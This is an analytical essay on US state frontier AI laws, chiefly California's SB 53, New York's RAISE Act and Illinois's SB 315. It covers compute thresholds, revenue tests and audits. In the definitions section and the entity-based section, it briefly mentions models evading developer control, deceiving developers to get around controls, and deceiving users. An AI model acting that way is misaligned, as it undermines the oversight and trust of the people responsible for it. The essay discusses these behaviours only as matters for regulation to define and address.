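# Who frontier AI regulation should cover, and whether transparency reports and audits are enough

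## What frontier AI laws regulate and how they came about

Frontier AI laws put legal duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, to prevent catastrophes such as a biological attack planned with an AI model's help. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one. The three laws put most of their duties on a few very large developers and rely mainly on publication. A company must publish on its website how it manages catastrophic risk, follow what it published, and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028. Members of Congress have proposed several bills, but as of early December 2026 Congress has passed none.

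### Frontier models and training compute

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. American statutes usually call such a model a foundation model. California's SB 53 defines this as a model that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and can adapt to a wide range of distinctive tasks. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the definition in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

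A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the most capable level. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way, and its examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have since overtaken them all. Defining frontier models by capability is awkward in a statute, because a developer cannot know exactly how capable a model will be until it exists. The state laws therefore use training compute as a proxy for capability.

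Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. During training, computers repeatedly run data through the model and adjust the weights. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step such as multiplying two numbers. All three state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. An earlier California bill defined a large computing cluster as one able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about twelve days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

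Few companies can afford to train frontier models. Bommasani and colleagues describe foundation models as "resource-intensive to produce", since they need large amounts of data and compute. The frontier models their report gives as examples came from eight companies, five American and three Chinese. But once a company has trained a model, many others can build on it. The basic case for regulating developers is that a small number of firms make decisions about testing and security that affect everyone downstream.

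### Scope and instruments

Two disagreements about these laws are easy to confuse. The first is over who and what the laws should cover. The American state laws cover developers that train models above a compute threshold, put the heaviest duties on those that also have high revenue, and address only catastrophic harm. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates general-purpose models as a class.

The other disagreement is about whether the laws do enough to regulate the companies they cover. So far, they rely mainly on safety frameworks, which describe how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk across its models, and transparency reports, which accompany the release of a particular model. Illinois has added a compliance audit, in which an outsider checks whether the developer obeys the law and follows its own framework. Some critics want an adequacy assessment, in which the outsider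 judges whether the safety measures are good enough, whatever the framework says. Others want binding safety standards, licenses or legal liability.

Which companies to regulate and what to require of them are separate questions, and a person can combine almost any answers to them. Someone could consistently think that a law covers the right ten companies but should require far more of them than publishing documents, or want light disclosure duties for hundreds of companies. The history of the California law shows what happens when the two questions get mixed together.

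### SB 1047 and its veto

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, was the first serious attempt at an American frontier AI law. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and both houses passed it in late August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the training compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

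SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than any of the three states' current laws. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down fully, and a written safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage caused in certain ways, or something comparably serious. If such a risk remained, the developer could not have released the model, or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Annual independent audits would have started in 2026. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations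 updating the definition of a covered model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting or handling sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He still agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols with enforceable consequences for bad actors.

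Taken at face value, these objections support a law that covers more models or regulates risky uses. They do little to justify a weaker law for the same large developers, which is roughly what California passed a year later.

### The California Report

After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars to work out an approach for the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group circulated a draft in March 2025 and released the final California Report on June 17. The report set out eight principles in the spirit of "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill.

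Much of the debate concerned missing information. Bommasani and colleagues found that AI companies had not settled on norms for transparency and that important areas remained opaque, including how companies acquire data and test models before release. They recommended disclosure requirements, whistleblower protections, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, a system for reporting harmful events after release, and ways to verify companies' safety claims independently. They called the thresholds that set a law's scope "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advised legislators to choose thresholds based on the outcome they want, and to keep the power to change both the metric and the cutoff.

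The report directly influenced the next bill, SB 53, whose findings copy one of the report's eight principles word for word. The bill followed the "verify" half of the slogan less closely. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments added annual third-party audits to carry out the working group's recommendations, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The text that passed did not include the audits.

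### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Wiener wrote both bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what he and his colleagues dropped from SB 1047: the required shutdown capability, the duties before training, the annual audits, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. They also dropped the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

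SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 but replaced its training-cost test with two tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and include summaries of their risk assessments in the transparency report. The civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignores its reporting duties faces no fine under the act's penalty clause.

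Two further definitions set the limits of the law. Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about by one of these routes:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
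- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers loss of control of a model, or unauthorized access to its weights, when either causes death or bodily injury. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

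SB 53 addresses Newsom's worry about smaller models only in a statement of intent. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

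New York also went from a strict bill to a milder law. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The first version, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, would have covered developers that spent more than $100 million on compute. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Accounts from 2025 usually describe this version, which is no longer the law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier article with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53's. It also gave a new office in its Department of Financial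 Services the power to write rules, including additional reporting requirements.

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, and blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reported. The definitions again match California's, but Illinois kept the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. The law will require auditing expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, and delaying the audit requirement until 2028 leaves time to build it. OpenAI endorsed the emerging three-state model as the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

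The table sets out the three laws in their final form. The general effective date for Illinois comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; some duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
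| Financial threshold for the heavier duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Publication duty | Safety framework; transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Safety framework; transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Safety framework, from 2028; transparency report for each new or substantially modified model |
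| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Audit duty | None | None | Annual independent compliance audit, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty for breach of the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

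Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, since the big developers offer their models nationwide. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. SB 53's findings acknowledge that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The statutes made that practice mandatory and added a fine for noncompliance, which matters most if a company would otherwise have stopped publishing.

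The federal government has mostly tried to restrain state AI regulation. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, according to CSIS, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge those laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override them. Federal rules could also replace parts of the state laws with the states' consent. California and New York may let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of their own incident reporting rules. Illinois offers a broader exemption, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

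## Thresholds based on training compute

Under a compute threshold, a law covers any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, trace the first example to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set the threshold at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 1047 had already adopted the number, and all three state laws kept it. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. As Caputo explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

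### Why lawmakers chose compute

A law that requires safety work before a model's release needs a threshold that developers can apply before release, and preferably before training. Training compute is suitable because a developer must decide the model's size, the amount of data and the number of chips in advance, and can use these to estimate the total number of operations. SB 53 counts the operations that a developer intends to use, so a company can come under the law before it finishes its first frontier model.

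Compute also roughly tracks capability. Scaling laws are observed regularities in how a model's prediction errors shrink as its developer adds data and compute. According to Caputo, these errors correlate reasonably well with performance on economically valuable tasks, although models sometimes have abilities that nobody forecast. The models trained with the most compute in a given year are therefore likely to be among that year's most capable.

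Most developers use far too little compute to reach the threshold. Training a leading model costs millions of dollars and usually takes specialized hardware, so Pistillo and colleagues argue that a compute threshold spares small companies, universities and individual researchers. They add that training compute is an objective measure that a regulator can verify after training.

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to weigh similar considerations when it reviews the law's definitions each year. The department must consider how early and how easily a person can tell whether the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

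### Estimating the compute of a training run

The standard estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, mostly its weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. The computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to change each parameter so that the model predicts better takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and the estimate for those models includes only the parameters used.

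GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, close to the 3 × 10^23 that Pistillo and colleagues cite.

Now take a hypothetical model with 10^12 active parameters, or one trillion. Its developer trains it on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, about as many as Caputo reported for leading models in early 2025:

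6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

The model is well above the EU's line and 10% short of the American one. Suppose the developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. If this takes a further 20% of compute, the total becomes:

1.2 × (9 × 10^25) = 1.08 × 10^26 operations

Whether this model counts as a frontier model depends on which compute is included. SB 53 includes compute used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material modifications, so the model qualifies in California. Researchers usually count only the final run of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and by that count it would fall below the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and SB 53's definition does not specify how to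 estimate it. For a model this close to the threshold, an ordinary measurement error could also change whether it qualifies.

A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 25,000 chips perform 10^19 operations per second and pass 10^26 operations in about 116 days. An inspector with access to the training logs and the chip records could check one estimate against the other.

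### Compute that the rules leave out

Caputo wrote in early 2025, when companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs and were turning to "reasoning" models, which generate a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. These steps use extra compute each time someone asks a question, and a training threshold does not count it. A user can get better answers from the same weights by letting the model run for longer. Caputo concluded that a threshold based on the scale of training might miss the real source of new capabilities, unless regulators stretched the EU's wording quite far.

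Part of this objection can be answered. Developers teach models to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning, and the state laws count that compute. By Pistillo and colleagues' account, so does the EU, which includes everything a developer does before deployment to enhance a model's capabilities. But the amount of compute used in this later stage is a poor guide to how much capability the stage adds. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. As Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss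 than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The test configurations differed, so small gaps in these scores mean little, but pretraining does not explain the ten-point rise across the Sonnet models or o3's lead over GPT-4.5.

Distillation creates another gap in these thresholds. A developer trains a small "student" model on text generated by a large "teacher" model, and the student acquires some of the teacher's skill with much less compute. Suppose a student with 5 × 10^10 parameters is trained on 10^13 tokens generated by a teacher with 10^12 active parameters. Training the student takes 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Generating the text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, or 2 × 10^25 in total. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model), so the student's total under EU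 rules is 2.3 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

The American definition does not mention synthetic data. It lists what the count "shall include", so a regulator could argue that other items count too, but a developer could just as reasonably leave them out. The choice makes no difference in this example, because even the fuller count is far below 10^26.

Developers also use compute on test runs and on runs they abandon. Pistillo and colleagues note that estimates normally leave these out. Leaving them out makes sense because an abandoned run contributes nothing directly to the final model's weights, and counting it would make coverage depend partly on how wasteful the developer had been. Total spending does show the size of a company's research effort, which is an argument for a separate test of company spending.

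A more worrying way to avoid the threshold would be to stop a run at 9 × 10^25 operations, declare the model finished and then continue training it under a new name. SB 53 prevents this by counting the compute used for both the original run and any modifications the developer makes to an earlier model.

Finally, each threshold applies to one model at a time, but companies can run many models as a team. Ten specialized models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations each would all fall below the American threshold, although their developer had used 3 × 10^26 operations in total. Caputo saw a related weakness in the AI Act's use of the word "model", since systems and agents built from models may themselves become significant sources of risk. A legislature could add up the training compute of models that a company sells as one product. That would not help when customers combine models from several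 companies, and a training threshold is probably the wrong tool for controlling what people build after release. The objection is weaker when the team consists of copies of a single model, because the law already covers any model above the threshold. If the copied model is below it, the question is whether the threshold is too high.

### A fixed number and changing technology

Better counting rules can close some of these gaps, but even a perfectly accurate count can miss a dangerous model, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes this effect as rising "software efficiency." If efficiency triples, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations to train takes 10^26, and a developer can build an equally capable model without crossing the American threshold.

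Progress may have sped up recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, examines OpenAI's tests of how well 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The measure of error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Larger training runs could account for some of the change, so it may not reflect better algorithms alone. Radar Digital also notes that indicators of the models' capabilities did not speed up as much, and that researchers have not agreed on why.

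A fixed compute threshold can exclude efficient frontier models, but as hardware gets cheaper, it can also gradually cover companies that are nowhere near the frontier. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that the amount of compute a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of 10^26 operations falls by 90% in seven years. Orrick, a law firm, warns in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that a growing number of developers could cross the threshold as a result.

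Lawmakers can update the threshold as algorithms improve. The AI Act requires the European Commission to keep the Act's criteria in line with the technology. California's process is weaker because SB 53 leaves any change to the legislature, which is a slow way to update the law if algorithms improve severalfold in a year. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

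Changing the threshold is also politically difficult, as a dispute in October 2026 showed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that set the threshold at 10^25 and that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He may be right in the long run, because hardware costs are falling. But a revenue or spending test can exempt startups without raising the compute threshold for everyone else.

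Pistillo and colleagues instead propose using compute only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would face closer scrutiny, such as tests of what they can do, and the results would determine any further duties. This works well for harmless models that use a lot of compute, since their developers can show that they are harmless and avoid heavier rules. But a dangerous model below the threshold would never reach the second stage, so the first filter should be set low enough to err on the side of catching too much. Most of the American laws' duties apply only to models above 10^26, so a threshold that is too high does more damage there than in a system with a low first filter.

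### Frontier models below the American line

Until recently, the possibility of training a frontier model with fewer than 10^26 operations was mostly theoretical. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. He attributed this to algorithmic progress, but called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and not discussing state law. Pachocki had proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

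*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the counting rule does not explain the result. The post also quoted Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

Kaplan did not say which models are above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thought several earlier Opus models were below it. If he is right, the threshold covers the company's strongest models but misses some that were close behind, or that led the field when they came out. Nesov also estimated that new training methods in 2026 made compute about three times as effective, but that matching the first Fable model would still take about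 10^26 operations, and matching its successor would take more. So the threshold might still cover the most dangerous models for now, if dangerous capabilities first appear at that level. These are an outsider's guesses, and Kaplan's disclosure covers only one company.

The legal consequences depend on whether a duty applies to specific models or to their developer. Suppose Anthropic trains a Claude model with 8 × 10^25 operations, without modifying a larger one, and releases it. SB 53 would not require a transparency report, because that duty applies only to new or substantially modified frontier models, and Anthropic's safety framework would not have to cover the model. If someone stole its weights and people died as a result, the theft would not be a critical safety incident, because the definitions of both that term and catastrophic risk are limited to frontier models. New York and Illinois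 define frontier models the same way as California, so the gap is much the same there.

SB 53 still covers Anthropic. Training one model above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer, and Kaplan's word "most" suggests that Anthropic has trained at least one. Its revenue puts it in SB 53's upper tier, so it has the full set of duties, but only for models above the line. Those duties include sending the state periodic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the models internally. Anthropic may well apply the same safety framework to its smaller models and publish reports on them, but SB 53 does not require it to. A competitor that kept every model below 10^26 would have no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue and however capable its models. The most serious implication of Kaplan's disclosure is that a developer could lawfully avoid SB 53 by improving its algorithms,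 without manipulating the compute count.

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many models are above either threshold. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an undated explainer, counts three above California's thresholds, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. But its count is probably old, because it says the Attorney General can change the law's definitions, a power that is not in the final law. Counts of models above the EU's 10^25 are also uncertain because they rely on outside estimates of training compute. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series and lowered his figure after the disclosure. California's transparency reports are unlikely to resolve the uncertainty. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, lists their required contents, which include a model's release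 date, intended uses and restrictions, but not its training compute. For now, verifying compute requires access to company records, though Pistillo and colleagues may be right that it is verifiable in principle.

### Triggers based on capability

An alternative is to base legal duties on what a model can do. Many developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these thresholds specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy a biological or chemical weapon. To test for this ability, a developer can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

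A trigger like this targets the danger directly, so it could cover an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and exempt a harmless one trained with 10^27. Developers also could not avoid the law by using better algorithms. But it does poorly on the criteria that California's Department of Technology must consider. A developer cannot run the tests until a model exists, the results take expertise to interpret, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests without access to the model.

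The tests are also unreliable. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role policymakers expected them to play. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once a model passes nearly every test, the tests can no longer establish an upper limit on what it can do. This is a serious problem if a developer's legal duties depend on showing that its model is below such a limit.

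Capability triggers also create a bad incentive. If heavier duties begin when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer benefits from not finding one, and a careful company would end up with more duties than a careless one. A developer could skip a test, or run it without the tools and effort that a determined attacker would use, and then report truthfully that it found nothing.

Legislators could avoid much of this by requiring the tests for every model above a fairly low compute threshold, and treating a model as dangerous until adequate tests suggest otherwise. The AI Act partly does this. Its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", but it presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have them, so a developer above that threshold gains nothing by skipping the tests. Legislators could also base duties on what a reasonable developer should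 have known. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts might treat high training compute as evidence that harm was foreseeable, which would make it harder for a developer who skipped tests to plead ignorance.

Kaplan's own proposal relies less on any single measure. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic wants limits that combine a model's final capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to developing new AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the labs' internal processes, which would make it harder to hide weak testing. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, similarly recommends a state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would depend on how a company uses its models, so it could apply regardless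 of how much compute the company used to train them.

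## Thresholds based on the size of the company

A developer with good algorithms can keep its models below a compute threshold but still look like a frontier AI company in other ways, such as spending billions of dollars on research. Under entity-based regulation, whether a law applies depends on features of the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a detailed case for this approach. Ketan Ramakrishnan is at Yale University, and Dean Ball worked on the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

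Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the developer as a whole, because the dangers of frontier AI come from everything a developer does, including how it guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses its own models. They add that models change much faster than the companies that make them, so a definition based on companies will last longer. In their view, rules on how people use AI would burden far more people and miss some of the worst risks. They conclude that a frontier AI law should apply to any company that passes a test such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research. They leave open how strict the law should be, from disclosure duties to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

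### Risks outside the model

Some dangers have little to do with the properties of any one model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and trains powerful models of its own. A developer might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Risks can also come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that has a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Either might be fairly safe alone, but the two together might not be.

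*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. This is not independent support, since Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's 48 authors.

The premise is persuasive, but it supports broad duties more than a company-based trigger. A law could cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and then regulate that company's security, staffing and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this combination could be a sensible step toward a fully entity-based law.

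SB 53 was once closer to this design. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyzed a July version under which training one model above the threshold would have brought a developer's other foundation models under the bill as well. The developer could have excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk, but would have had to explain how. By September, according to the committee's second analysis, amendments had removed all models below the threshold. The July version would have covered the Claude models that, according to Kaplan, used fewer than 10^26 operations, as long as Anthropic had trained at least one model above the threshold.

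The final law still has some company-wide requirements. Large developers must describe their internal governance and how they manage the risks of using frontier models internally. But the cybersecurity part of the safety framework concerns the weights of unreleased models, so a developer could comply fully without saying how it protects its algorithms.

### Whether companies change more slowly than models

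To show how quickly models change, Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It came out a few months after the full-size o1 and matched the larger model in mathematics and coding. They thought it unlikely that o3-mini had used 10^26 operations. Kaplan's disclosure is stronger evidence for the same point, because he was describing his own company's models. By 2026, compute no longer reliably identified frontier models, but it was easy to tell that Anthropic was a frontier developer.

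A law that regulates models must also define what counts as a new one. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and attach new software, so requiring a report for every small change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose that companies report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency they have found in any of their models. A company would also report between those dates if it made a decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. This would avoid disputes about whether an update is a new model, but somebody would still have to decide which gains are substantial.

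New companies can reach the frontier quickly, which weakens this premise. Three business groups that wanted SB 53 amended, including the California Chamber of Commerce, cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their letter, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the California Report's warning that thresholds based on the developer "may inadvertently ignore key players". A spending threshold will usually cover established leaders, but it may miss a newcomer that spends efficiently.

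Algorithmic progress also makes spending a worse measure of danger. A developer that needs less compute to match last year's best model probably needs less money too. The effect could be large for developers behind the frontier, but it should be smaller for the leading companies, which have tended to put any savings into more research. After reading Kaplan's figures, backslashN worried that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be dangerous, or might be already.

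Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. If dangerous capabilities spread to many developers, they think entity-based regulation may not be adequate, although the most advanced companies would still need special attention. They say "we do not have any very good answer" to how everyone else should be regulated. They suggest a separate entity-based law if there are few risky developers, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are many.

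### Rules on how people use AI

The paper's main example of use-based regulation is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions materially affected people's access to jobs or services. It also covered small decisions that fed into larger ones. An employer might therefore have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The employer in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a small business, which the bill would have exempted by their own description, but a larger employer would have had the same problem.

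The example shows that a broad law on uses can burden a great many ordinary businesses, but not that every law on uses would. A rule for companies that make synthetic DNA, for instance, would affect very few people.

A better argument in the paper is that if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will probably be unable to detect this, and they may be the ones it deceives. A duty on users would then be useless. This is a good reason to regulate developers, but a compute threshold does that too. The case for a company-based trigger over a compute threshold therefore depends mainly on how fast models change.

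### The comparison with banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug companies. American law regulates many financial institutions as companies, with requirements that depend on features such as size. Financial products vary and change quickly, and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug law instead begins with the individual product. A drug takes years to develop, and nothing the company does after shipping it will normally make it more dangerous.

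Most commercial AI models resemble the financial product because they run on computers the developer controls, the developer keeps changing them, and a user may find a way around their safeguards at any time. Models whose weights anyone can download resemble it less. The developer can no longer monitor or withdraw them after publishing the weights, so their state on the day of release matters much more, as it does for a drug that has already shipped.

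Small banks need a charter and face regular supervision, and larger banks have extra duties. The paper does not draw this lesson from banking. Its sample trigger has no lower tier, so a developer just under $1 billion would have no duties.

### The tests in use

All three state laws combine the compute threshold with a revenue test. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, California added the test to SB 53 in July 2025 to avoid overburdening startups, and set it at $100 million, a figure Anthropic had used in its transparency proposal. Until then, the bill had relied on compute alone. Only developers spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" would reach 10^26 operations, according to a draft finding.

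In September the legislature raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, one of many changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The same amendments created the lower tier of frontier developers. Among companies that have trained a frontier model, one with $300 million in revenue would have had the full set of duties under the July amendments, and one with $50 million would have had none. Both now have only the basic duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law.

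In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed a different test on July 23, 2026, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier federal draft had used $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to ArcaMax. The new bill, H.R. 9925, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It counts revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and checks both totals on the first day of each month. It has two tiers:

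- a large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending;
- a very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

A company in either tier must also have trained a frontier model, or started to. Very large developers have additional duties.

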